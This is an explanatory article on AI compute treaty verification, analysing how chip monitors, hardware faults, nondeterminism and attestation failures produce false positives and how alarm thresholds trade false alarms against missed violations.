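# Alarm thresholds and tolerable false-positive rates in compute treaty verification

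## Monitored chips, alarms and the two kinds of error

Compute treaty verification means checking that a party to an AI agreement uses its AI chips only as the agreement allows. ("Compute" means computing power.) The verifier may be a rival state or a body that the treaty creates. The operator owns and runs the chips. Much of the literature calls the operator the "prover", a term from computer security, because it must prove compliance to someone who does not trust it. Automatic monitors will sometimes flag trouble where there is none, so the parties must agree in advance how strong a signal justifies an alarm.

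An AI accelerator is a processor that performs the arithmetic of neural networks, mostly multiplications of large tables of numbers, by running many thousands of operations at once. Draft agreements use Nvidia's H100 as the standard unit and convert other chips into "H100-equivalents". Developers use accelerators both for training, which produces a new model, and for inference, which runs a finished model to answer requests. The drafts mainly target large training runs, but the same chip can do either job, so counting chips does not show whether they are being used for training.

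Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), give the full text of such a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic) and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. They estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24. Anyone with a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would need 18 days to reach the lower threshold and about five years to reach the upper one, assuming each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly 40 percent of its peak in 16-bit arithmetic.

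Training also takes data, algorithms, staff and electricity. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) compare these with chips as things to monitor. Data and algorithms have almost no physical footprint, and electricity has many other uses, whereas high-end chips are specialized and bulky. The chips also come from very few places. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and that only ASML builds the most advanced lithography machines. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers, partly because distributed training lets many small sites act as one large one.

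No treaty of this kind is in force, and none looks close. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents, at a summit that CBS News said produced no major breakthroughs (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). In Shenzhen in November the two presidents agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury secretary (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither commitment caps training. The dispute over AI chips and export controls remained open (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

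Technical designs for verification are further along than the diplomacy. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of checking, from security features inside chips to whistleblower programs. Cankaya's MIRI working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes a system of network taps and random audits that a verifier could retrofit to existing data centers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) places the monitoring at the link between a data center and the outside world. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) treats export enforcement as a trial run, with checks on where chips are, who uses them and for what. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every GPU-hour by type of work, and argue that extra auditing could hold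 the error to about 6 percent even under adversarial pressure. In the newest proposal, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) distinguish oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based methods and acknowledge that these vary in maturity. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight earlier proposals and found that seven include on-site inspectors, but only three include rerunning the operator's declared workloads.

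### An illustrative fleet

A hypothetical operator has 200,000 H100-class chips, all declared and in monitored facilities. That is about 1 percent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide that Koopmanschap and Barten cite from the research group Epoch AI. The fleet can do up to 200,000 chip-days of work each day.

At the speed assumed above, a banned run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 29,000 chip-days. The whole fleet could finish it in three and a half hours. An operator with more patience could give it some 960 chips for a month, just under half a percent of the fleet's time. (Chips scattered among other jobs train inefficiently, so the real figure would be higher.)

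Half a percent is a small share to detect. If the 6 percent error in Dean and Larsen's scheme meant that 6 percent of chip-hours were mislabeled, it would amount to 12,000 chips in this fleet, enough to complete the banned run in two and a half days. The scheme may be accurate enough for its purpose, which is to measure how a company divides its compute between kinds of work, but it would not be accurate enough to enforce a cap on single runs. Baker and colleagues warn that methods based on sampling and approximation may not reliably distinguish small violations from statistical noise, which is one reason they consider only uses of thousands of chips over several months.

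### What reaches the verifier

Cankaya assumes the worst case, in which the operator is a government and all its companies acting together to cheat, and the verifier is equally capable and wants to steal the operator's models, code and training data. The operator therefore will not give the verifier free access to its machines, so the verifier gets traces of the work and seldom the work itself. This protects secrets, but it also makes a flag (one detector crossing its threshold for one chip, sample or time window) hard to interpret.

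Chip telemetry consists of the readings a chip and its server produce about their own operation, such as utilization, memory traffic and temperature. Readings are flagged when they resemble training but the operator declared inference, or when they match no declared job. Scher and Thiergart expect that workloads will be difficult to classify from such outside measures if a state disguises its work. Classification becomes more feasible if the verifier has temporary access to the code and can collect correctly labeled examples.

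The verifier uses power meters and other analog sensors outside the chip for compute accounting, which means checking that declared jobs add up to the work the hardware did. Baker and colleagues give three signs of a large hidden workload: declared jobs run slower than they should, chips draw more power than those jobs need, or the detailed physical signature differs from the expected one. A flag means that some activity is unaccounted for, but doesn't establish that it is prohibited, since an operator that merely ran its jobs badly could produce much the same signs.

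A network tap, by contrast, copies the traffic on a cable and computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the data changes and from which nobody can recover the data. Only the hashes leave the building. The operator keeps the underlying traffic or the means to reproduce it. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and challenges the operator to feed the matching data into a sealed audit environment on site. If the data is missing or does not produce the recorded hash, the operator fails the challenge outright under Cankaya's rules. A dead disk would also cause a failure, so in practice those rules require the operator to store data carefully.

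The next check, recomputation, takes place inside the audit environment. Each side has its own trusted computer, which reruns the sampled job from the operator's description. When the output does not match the record, Cankaya allows three explanations: the description was false, the setup had a technical problem, or the job was not what the operator claimed. The two computers may also disagree with each other, in which case no result leaves the room and the disagreement starts an investigation. The verifier can abuse this by rigging a device to fail, because each failure leaks one bit of information. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to agree on a budgeted fault rate and to treat any higher rate as suspicious.

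In signed attestation, the chip uses a secret key to sign a certificate stating what code and data produced a given result. A missing or invalid certificate raises a flag, as does one that contradicts the declaration. The larger worry is a violation that raises no flag, because anyone who breaks the chip's security can forge a valid certificate that matches the declaration. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 across its own and AMD's technologies of this type.

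Inspectors can check locations simply by counting chips and installing cameras, in which case a flag is a chip that is not at its registered location. The remote version times a chip's replies to servers at known places. A signal in optical fiber covers roughly 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so a reply within one millisecond puts the chip no more than about 100 kilometers away. A late reply raises a flag, but network congestion can also delay the reply of a chip that is where it should be. Delay can only make a chip seem farther away than it is, so a cheat who wants a distant chip to seem near needs its private key. Scher and Thiergart identify the key as the main security problem, because another device that has it can answer in the chip's place.

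### Thresholds and errors

Most of these detectors produce a score and raise a flag when it reaches a chosen threshold. For example, a power meter's score might be the percentage by which measured energy exceeds what the declared jobs should need. A 2 percent threshold would catch small diversions but also flag many badly tuned jobs. Raising it to 10 percent would avoid flagging those jobs but miss the small diversions. An alarm is more serious than a flag. It notifies the treaty parties that pooled flags have crossed a separate, agreed threshold.

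Either kind of threshold can go wrong in two ways.

| | Signal raised | No signal raised |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator complies** | False positive | Correct pass |
| **Operator violates** | Detection | Miss |

The upper row gives the false-positive rate, the share of compliant cases that raise a signal. The lower row gives the detection probability, the chance that the verifier catches a violation of a stated size within a stated time. The size has to be stated because a detector that reliably catches 10,000 diverted chips may be useless against 960. Baker and colleagues observe that an operator who wanted to cheat would choose the route where detection is least likely, so a system with one excellent check and one poor one is about as good as the poor one.

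The share of flags that point to real violations depends on both error rates and on the base rate, which is how common violations are among all the cases tested. No one has measured the base rate because no compute treaty exists, but it will be low if most parties keep most of their promises.

A false-positive rate means nothing without a unit. A rate of 1 in 10,000 per chip per year gives the illustrative fleet 20 false flags a year. The same rate per chip per day gives 20 a day, or 7,300 a year. If the detector scores every chip once a minute and the rate applies to each score, the verifier gets 28,800 false flags a day, which is more than 500,000 times as many as under the yearly rate. If the rate applies to each sampled workload, every million workloads screened would produce 100 false flags, and Cankaya expects the system to screen millions a day.

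A detection probability can also mislead when its time period is left out, because it can seem too low. A 10 percent chance of catching a violation each day becomes about 96 percent over a month if the days are independent.

### Cankaya's dilemma

Cankaya's design leans on an idea from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, the covert adversary: a cheat who wants to go on looking honest. The prospect of exposure deters such a party when

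*p* × *C* > *G*

where *p* is the probability of detection, *C* the cost of getting caught and *G* the expected gain from cheating. An openly hostile attacker can try again after every failure. A covert one is finished after the first, so random sampling only has to catch a single instance of cheating.

This works if everyone can tell when a violation has been detected, and Cankaya acknowledges that they often cannot. A failed hash might result from evasion, a cosmic ray that flipped a bit, or audit software that misjudged an unusual case. If the verifier treats every such mismatch as a deliberate violation, "the agreement will quickly collapse under false positives". But deterrence weakens if the parties get used to blaming mismatches on malfunction, because a cheater can then use the same excuse. If the parties dismiss a share *e* of genuine detections, the condition for deterrence becomes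 *p*(1 − *e*)*C* > *G*. When they dismiss 80 percent, a detector that catches 90 percent of violations deters no better than one that catches 18 percent with none excused.

As a remedy, Cankaya proposes that engineers test the system before deployment to learn which false positives are typical and where they come from. The parties would also agree on a procedure of escalating disclosure and investigation that always ends in a finding of either technical error or malice. Cankaya leaves the design of that procedure open as a partly political question.

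This standard is too demanding to apply to every mismatch. A flipped bit may leave no evidence to investigate. Suppose the illustrative fleet produces 20 innocent mismatches a day and a hidden training run adds five more. Pursuing every case to a firm verdict would mean more than 9,000 investigations a year, and dismissing every case would let the run continue. Each mismatch caused by the run may be indistinguishable from an innocent one, but the verifier might detect cheating from the 30-day total, which would be 750 instead of the 600 expected from experience.

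## Why chips in honest use raise flags

The 20 innocent mismatches a day in that example were an assumption. Working data centers offer some evidence on the true figure, though engineers collected nearly all of it to keep training jobs running. Hardware breaks. Some chips return wrong answers with no error message, and even healthy chips can give different answers to the same problem. Software updates can make honest machines fail attestation, and slow networks can make chips seem to be in the wrong place. (A classifier may also mistake inference for training, at a rate that depends on its threshold.)

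### Broken hardware

The most useful public record is Meta's *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), which describes a recurring training job on about 32,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common type of AI accelerator). The chips in such a job are synchronized, so one failure stops them all until the job restarts from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model. The job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, and hardware caused 78 percent of them.

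With eight chips per server, the illustrative fleet has 25,000 servers. At Meta's rate, it would have about 58 interruptions a day (25 × 2.3 = 57.5). The table splits these in the same proportions as Meta's 678 recorded interruptions. The last column is an inference, since Meta had no treaty monitors running.

| Cause | Share of Meta's interruptions | Per day in the illustrative fleet | Probable effect on a treaty monitor |
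|---|---|---|---|
| GPU memory and compute faults | 31% | 18 | Telemetry stops, declared job ends early |
| Faults in PCIe devices (components on the server's internal links) and disks | 22% | 13 | Server goes silent, stored records may be lost |
| Maintenance, kernel faults and reboots | 18% | 10 | Server must pass attestation again |
| Network faults and communication timeouts | 14% | 8 | Jobs stall, gaps appear in traffic |
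| Software bugs | 7% | 4 | Declared job ends early |
| Numerical errors and silent data corruption | 5.5% | 3 | Recomputation gives a different result |
| Other and unknown | 2% | 1 | Varies |

Most of these faults would trip a monitor that looks for missing data but seldom one that looks for excess work, because a dead chip draws little power and sends no traffic. Only the three or so numerical errors a day leave a wrong result, which a false declaration would also produce. Disk faults can also make an honest operator fail a hash challenge. Meta traced a growing number of these disk faults to a firmware bug that made disks read-only.

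Fifty-eight interruptions a day is probably low. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a cluster of 504 newer Nvidia B200 chips that had 17 failures in 55 days, or 4.9 per 1,000 servers per day. Lablup, which makes software for managing such clusters, also cites Meta's earlier Llama 3 run, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 H100s, or about 3.8 per 1,000 servers per day. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs, or 6.4 per 1,000 servers per day, which is hard to reconcile with their own rate of 2.3. Across these four rates, the illustrative fleet would have between 58 and 160 interruptions a day. The sources define failures somewhat differently, and operators differ in how diligently they deal with faults. At Meta, faulty GPU compute fell from the top cause of interruptions to the fourth after engineers fixed specific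 failure modes and aggressively isolated malfunctioning chips.

The mix of faults also varies between systems. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 855 days of error logs from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois with 1,168 Nvidia GPUs. Delta's H100s were still in early deployment, so the main results concern the older A40 and A100 models. On those, memory was over 30 times more reliable than the rest of the GPU hardware, whereas in Meta's run memory was the largest single cause of interruptions. A verifier could not safely assume that a new generation of chips will have the same error rates as the previous one.

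Many faults on Delta would never have reached a verifier. The chips correct single flipped bits in memory without logging them. Errors on NVLink, the connection between GPUs in a server, occurred every 6.9 hours across the system, but about a third of the affected jobs finished successfully, apparently because the hardware detected the damaged data and resent it. Other faults could raise flags. A GPU that loses contact with its power management unit may be unable to change its clock frequency, and a power meter could then show a draw that does not fit the declared job.

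Each of Delta's GPU servers was available 99.5 percent of the time. At that rate, about 125 servers in the illustrative fleet, with 1,000 chips between them, would be down at any moment. About 960 chips could finish the banned run in a month, so an operator could in principle hide the run by reporting those chips as broken. Inspectors might look for chips that stay "broken" for weeks, but honest fleets also have servers with persistent problems. In Lablup's cluster, three of 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of multi-server training.

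Slow servers may be a bigger problem than dead ones, because Baker and colleagues list a declared job that runs slower than it should as one of the signs of hidden work. Two of the servers that Lablup's operators kept excluding had slowed down. Such servers may not report an error code, and the operators noticed them only by comparing the speed of different sessions. Lablup also cites Lin and colleagues, who found that slow workers affected 42.5 percent of jobs in production training clusters and wasted 10.4 percent of GPU time, mostly because work was unevenly divided and not because hardware was faulty. In Meta's 32,000-GPU run, recovering from failures took another 3 to 5 percent. The hidden run needs only half a percent of the compute, so accounting that allowed for 10 percent waste would leave room for about 20,000 diverted chips, enough to finish the banned run in a day and a half.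 The verifier would therefore need logs that explain most of the waste job by job.

### Silent data corruption

Silent data corruption occurs when hardware returns a wrong result without signaling an error. In large training runs, the usual cause is a latent defect that appears only at certain loads or temperatures, or after long wear. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), Meta attributed six of the interruptions recorded over 54 days of Llama 3 training to silent corruption, and Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini. Intensive AI training may bring out defects that the factory's stress tests missed.

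Counting faulty machines is more informative than counting errors, because a few machines can cause many errors. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) cites an analysis in which about 1 in 1,000 machines in Meta's fleet were affected. In the 32,000-GPU run, Salpekar and colleagues traced all 37 interruptions from numerical errors or silent corruption to seven servers, or roughly 1 in 570. At these rates, the illustrative fleet would have between 25 and 44 bad servers, which would keep producing the three numerical errors a day until someone removed them. Such machines are hard to find. Meta's investigations lasted from several hours to several days, and in one case the visible damage was 32 parameters out of two trillion.

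These figures count only corruption that somebody noticed. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent defects in the circuits of a data-center GPU and examined about 600 million corrupted values. About half had turned to zero, 48 percent were wrong but valid numbers, and only 1 percent were infinities or "not a number" codes, which are what software checks often look for. Recomputation compares whole results, so it could expose corruption the operator had missed. A new verification system might therefore find more numerical faults in an honest fleet than the operator's records would predict.

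It would not find them reliably, though. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) took 15 servers that had failed a cloud provider's tests for silent corruption, paired each with a healthy server, and ran identical training on both. They corrected the faulty server's results after each step of the calculation so that errors could not build up. Three of the 15 showed no corruption in this test. On the worst, an average of 2.9 percent of the values in one type of calculation were wrong, and on most of the others the share was below 1 in 10,000. The errors also came in bursts, with long stretches in which all the results matched.

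If a declared job fails recomputation, the verifier could rerun it on the server that produced the original result. A second wrong answer would point to bad hardware, but a correct answer would not show that the operator had lied, because the fault may have been dormant during the rerun.

### Why the same job gives different answers

Healthy chips can also produce different results from the same calculation. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each operation, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

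An AI chip adds billions of numbers, splitting the work among many parallel units. The order of the additions depends on the kernel, the small program that runs a particular operation, and kernels vary with the chip model and software version. The order also depends on batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and the batch size changes with demand, so the same request can go through a different sequence of additions at different times. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text to a few specialized parts of the network, other users' requests can also affect which parts handle it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which He and Thinking Machines Lab gave one large model the same input 1,000 times, with deliberate randomness turned off, and got 80 different outputs.

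Karvonen and colleagues designed a test that tolerates this noise. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each step the model computes a score for every possible token, and the software adds a random number to each score and picks the highest total. If the operator and the verifier use the same random seed, an honest rerun should nearly always pick the same token. Where it does not, the verifier calculates how badly the operator's token lost:

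δ = (ℓ<sub>v</sub> + *T*g<sub>v</sub>) − (ℓ<sub>o</sub> + *T*g<sub>o</sub>)

Here ℓ is the model's score for a token, g is the shared random number and *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness affects the choice. The subscript v marks the token from the verifier's rerun, and o marks the token the operator reported. If the two tokens are the same, δ is zero. Rounding tends to produce a small δ, because it usually changes the choice only when two tokens were almost tied. The verifier caps extreme values, averages δ over a batch of tokens and raises a flag if the average exceeds a threshold. It chooses the threshold using outputs from setups it trusts.

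To measure how much honest setups differ, the researchers ran three models on two types of GPU, with two software engines and different ways of dividing the work. For two of the models, every honest setup matched the rerun on about 99 percent of tokens. The third, Qwen3-30B-A3B, was noisier.

| How the operator ran Qwen3-30B-A3B | Complies with the declaration? | Tokens that match the verifier's rerun |
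|---|---|---|
| Same GPU type and software as the verifier | Yes | nearly 100% |
| Work split over four GPUs | Yes | 98% |
| Older GPU type | Yes | 97% |
| Different software engine | Yes | 95% |
| Working memory cut to 8-bit precision | No | 96% |
| Model cut to 4-bit precision | No | 93% |
| Wrong random seed | No | 85% |

The honest operator with a different engine matches less often than the cheat who cut the precision of the working memory, so no threshold on the match rate alone could clear the honest operator and still flag the cheat. Using δ did not solve the problem either, because the honest operator's engine also produced unusually large gaps. Karvonen and colleagues judged the divergence too large to accept as noise and left the engine out of their main honest baseline for that model. The parties to a treaty would have to negotiate which engines to accept, perhaps by listing the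 software that operators may use.

With the engine excluded, the test separated the 4-bit model from honest runs almost perfectly using about 1,000 tokens, and it needed about 10,000 to do the same for the reduced working memory. Both results assume a false-positive rate of 1 percent per batch. That rate may be good enough for a customer checking a supplier, but a verifier that tested one batch per chip per day in the illustrative fleet would get 2,000 false flags a day.

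Mistakes in the declaration could cause mismatches too. Karvonen and colleagues tested five public services that offer the same small Llama model, and three diverged noticeably from the reference. Two of the three were using an older template for formatting conversations, which probably explains much of the difference. Operators may also not know what their own systems are doing. In 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a bug had prevented one of its services from choosing the most likely tokens and had gone undetected for weeks.

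The treaty could instead require deterministic computation, which fixes the order of every operation. Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab showed that this can remove much of the variation as long as the model, software and chip type stay the same. In the study by Ma and colleagues, all 15 healthy servers produced identical results under a compiler that enforces a fixed order. Meta uses deterministic training to find corrupt servers, but has to switch off some performance optimizations. If operators accepted this, rounding could no longer explain a mismatch, which would then point to faulty hardware or a wrong declaration. Karvonen and colleagues tested only inference, on models of up to 30 billion parameters. No comparable study appears to give honest operators' mismatch rates for segments of a large training run, which a treaty would most need to check.

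### Attestation after software updates

An attestation system, such as the open-source Keylime for Linux servers, typically compares hashes of a machine's firmware and software with a list of approved values. A legitimate update changes the hashes, so an updated machine fails the check until the verifier adds the new values to its list. A missing entry for one harmless file is enough to cause a failure.

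No operator of a large deployment of Keylime or a similar system seems to have published how often honest machines fail attestation, but failures could be frequent. If the operator of the illustrative fleet updated its 25,000 servers over 30 days and the verifier's list lacked one file from the update, about 830 servers carrying 6,700 chips would newly fail each day. That is many times the number of hardware interruptions, and all the failures would have a single cause. Operators could prevent this by submitting every update for approval before installing it, but with an urgent security patch they would have to either leave the hole open during the review or fail attestation.

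### Late replies in location checks

Ping-based location checks estimate a chip's distance remotely by timing its replies. *Secure Client and Server Geolocation Over the Internet* (2019) attributes most of their error to the step that converts delay into distance. If congestion adds one millisecond to the reply of a chip 50 kilometers away, the verifier can only tell that the chip is within 150 kilometers, so the chip fails a 100-kilometer limit.

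The verifier can reduce false flags by testing each chip several times and keeping the quickest reply. If one reply in ten is late and the delays are independent, all five replies from a chip will be late once in 100,000 checks, or for an average of two chips each time the verifier checks the whole fleet. But delays are often not independent. After a cable break, for example, every reply may take a longer route for days. A chip that is down cannot reply at all, so at Delta's availability, missing replies from about 1,000 chips could far outnumber the late ones.

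*Tracking AI Chips*, an October 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares five kinds of location check for export controls. The researchers judged that only ping-based checks and physical inspections were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. The simulations compare costs and expected detections, but do not measure how often a chip in the right place fails the check in the field. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, who described the work to Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, describes flags as leads for investigators. That use can tolerate far more false positives than automatic penalties could.

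Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying each chip by its physical quirks instead of by its secret key. Their method re-identified up to 100 percent of GPUs in small-scale tests, but a method with 99.9 percent accuracy would still misidentify 200 of the fleet's 200,000 chips in every round.

### What a pilot would have to measure

Nobody has published the rate at which a full set of treaty monitors flags a compliant fleet, although operators have counted interruptions and researchers have tested single detectors. The 58 interruptions a day can't be used as that rate, because one fault might trigger several monitors or none, and the largest sources of flags may be updates and slow jobs, which barely appear in Meta's table.

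Testing the system before deployment, as Cankaya proposes, could supply the missing rate. If 1,000 chips in honest use ran for 30 days and raised no flags, the verifier could be 95 percent confident that the true rate was below 3 in 30,000, or 1 in 10,000 per chip per day. (If an event never occurs in *n* independent trials, the 95 percent upper limit on its rate is about 3/*n*.) That would still allow up to 20 false flags a day in the illustrative fleet. Lowering that limit to two a day would take ten times as many chip-days without a flag.

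Even a pilot with no faults could be misleading, because some faults appear only at scale. Lablup's partners saw no storage bottleneck in tests on two to four servers, but found one when about 60 trained together. A pilot with 1,000 chips would use 125 servers, and the illustrative fleet has 25,000.

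## Setting the threshold of a single detector

A pilot would give the verifier many scores from chips in honest use, but the parties would still have to decide how high a score must be to count as a flag. Signal detection theory treats this choice as a trade-off between false alarms and missed violations. The theory grew out of radar research in the 1940s and 1950s, when operators had to tell faint echoes from noise. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) lists medicine, justice, manufacturing and the military among the fields that face diagnostic problems.

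### Moving the cut

The power meter described earlier scores each chip by its percentage of excess energy. Suppose, using invented figures, that chips in honest use average 0 percent, chips with a hidden job average 6 percent, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The two curves overlap, because a chip running a badly tuned honest job can score 4 percent, and so can a chip with a hidden job. A better detector would shrink the overlap but probably not remove it. CREATE's *Scurich SDT project Final Report* (2022) describes the same problem in airline passenger screening, where the scores of dangerous and harmless people overlap however accurate the algorithm is, so somebody has to choose a threshold.

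| Threshold | Honest chips flagged | Chips with hidden work flagged | Likelihood ratio at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16% | 98% | 0.2 |
| 4% | 2.3% | 84% | 4.5 |
| 6% | 0.13% | 50% | 90 |
| 8% | 0.003% | 16% | 1,800 |
| 10% | 0.00003% | 2.3% | 36,000 |

Raising the threshold from 2 to 6 percent removes more than 99 percent of the false flags, but also about half of the detections. To reduce false flags and increase detections at the same time, inspectors need a better detector, one that moves the two curves apart or makes them narrower. Engineers measure the separation by *d*′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, which is 3 in this example.

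A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection probability against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. A useless detector produces a diagonal line, because it flags honest and violating chips equally often. A perfect detector's curve reaches the top left corner, because at some threshold it catches every violation and flags no honest chips. Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen violating chip scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one.

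The power meter misses 84 percent of violations at a false-positive rate of 0.003 percent, even though the area under its ROC curve is 0.98 out of a possible 1. Most of that area lies over false-positive rates that would be too high for any treaty. A verifier would care almost entirely about the far left edge of the curve, which contributes very little to the area.

### Fixing the false-positive rate

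The last column of the table gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable a score is under violation as under compliance. For a score of 6 percent, the ratio is 90.

In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proposed setting a limit on the false-positive rate and then maximizing the detection probability. They proved that the best test under this rule flags every observation whose likelihood ratio exceeds a constant, which is chosen so that the false-positive rate equals the limit.

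A detector might report three suspicious patterns. Pattern A appears in 0.2 percent of honest cases and 20 percent of violations, pattern B in 0.8 percent and 40 percent, and pattern C in 1 percent and 30 percent. A verifier that accepts a false-positive rate of 1 percent can reach that limit by raising an alarm on C alone, which catches 30 percent of violations, or on both A and B, which catches 60 percent. The likelihood ratios are 100 for A, 50 for B and 30 for C. The verifier catches the most violations by choosing the patterns with the highest ratios first.

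For the power meter, the likelihood ratio rises steadily with the score, so a single threshold on the score is the Neyman–Pearson test. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the threshold is 4.65 percent and the meter detects 75 percent of violations, the most that any test using the same reading could detect at that rate.

A real verifier seldom knows both curves. It can record honest work, but it has to guess what a violation looks like, because the cheater chooses the method. It can run the detector on the recorded honest work and set the threshold so that the agreed share of scores lies above it. This fixes the false-positive rate if future honest work resembles the recordings. The verifier still has to measure the detection probability separately, and the result holds only for the violations it tested.

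### Weighing the costs

One way to choose the false-positive rate, which the Neyman–Pearson rule leaves open, is to assign a loss to each kind of error. Let *b* be the base rate, *C*<sub>F</sub> the loss from a false alarm and *C*<sub>M</sub> the loss from a miss. Suppose the detector reports a score *x*, which honest cases produce with probability *f*<sub>0</sub>(*x*) and violations with probability *f*<sub>1</sub>(*x*).

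Flagging the case does harm only if the operator is honest, so its expected cost is proportional to (1 − *b*) × *f*<sub>0</sub>(*x*) × *C*<sub>F</sub>. Letting it pass does harm only if there is a violation, so the expected cost is proportional to *b* × *f*<sub>1</sub>(*x*) × *C*<sub>M</sub>. The verifier should flag when letting the case pass would cost more. Rearranged, the condition is

*f*<sub>1</sub>(*x*) / *f*<sub>0</sub>(*x*) > [(1 − *b*) / *b*] × [*C*<sub>F</sub> / *C*<sub>M</sub>]

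The left side is the likelihood ratio. If one case in 1,000 is a violation and a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the right side is 999 × 1/10, or about 100. The verifier should flag a case only if the evidence is at least 100 times as probable under violation as under compliance. For the power meter, this gives a threshold of 6.1 percent, a false-positive rate of 0.12 percent and a detection probability of 49 percent.

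A case exactly at the threshold likelihood ratio of 100 is still about ten times as likely to be innocent as guilty, because the odds before the signal were 999 to 1 against a violation, and dividing them by 100 leaves about 10 to 1. Flagging is worthwhile at those odds only because a miss is ten times as harmful as a false alarm. The threshold is very sensitive to both the prior odds and the relative harm of the two errors.

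| Base rate | Miss 10 times as costly | Miss 100 times as costly | Miss 1,000 times as costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |

Doctors face the same choice when deciding which screening results count as positive. The National Academies' *The Optimal Criterion for Positivity in Screening* uses the same inputs, which are the prevalence of a disease and the separate distributions of test results in people with and without it. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* argues that changing the proportion of violations in the training examples has little effect on the classifiers that standard methods produce. This is a reason to account for the base rate and the costs in the threshold instead.

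Doctors can estimate prevalence from past patients, but the base rate of treaty violations is unknown and may depend on the threshold itself, since a lax threshold could tempt an operator to cheat. States would find it even harder to agree on how harmful each kind of error is. A false alarm mostly harms the monitored state and a miss mostly harms its rival, so the two would calculate different thresholds from the same formula.

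Fixing the false-positive rate avoids that argument, because the parties can measure the rate on compliant chips. But any rate they choose still implies a judgment about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. At a rate of 1 percent, the power meter's threshold has a likelihood ratio of about 12. With a base rate of 1 in 1,000, this threshold is the best choice only if a miss is about 84 times as bad as a false alarm. Negotiators who picked 1 percent because it was a round number would have accepted that 84-to-1 weighting without discussing it.

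### Three detectors from 2026

In April, Ansari (2026) noted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that no published study gave false-positive rates for detecting training from power use. Earlier classifiers had recognized training with 95 percent accuracy, but in cooperative cloud settings. Since April, three groups have published tests of detectors placed at increasing distances from the processor.

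In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine telemetry readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power draw, to detect training. They sampled the readings once a second during about 1,400 jobs on nine GPU models, ranging from a laptop card to the B200, and summarized each 30-second window with 166 statistics. Their classifier is a random forest, which combines the votes of several hundred decision trees to estimate the probability that the chip is training. On runs not used to develop it, the classifier labeled 98.2 percent of windows correctly. It caught 98.9 percent of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the others.

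Because the classifier produces a probability, its user can change the threshold without retraining. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator to set the threshold low, to catch every training run, and a cloud provider to set it higher, to avoid flagging legitimate customers. Their results depend on the readings being genuine. An operator that controls a chip's software could replace the readings with false ones, so the method needs tamper-resistant hardware that is not yet ready to deploy.

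A sensor that belongs to the verifier avoids this weakness. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and sampled the current ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their random forest classifier first separates AI work from other work, then separates training from inference. When tested on language models left out of its training data, it assigned the correct one of these three classes 97 percent of the time.

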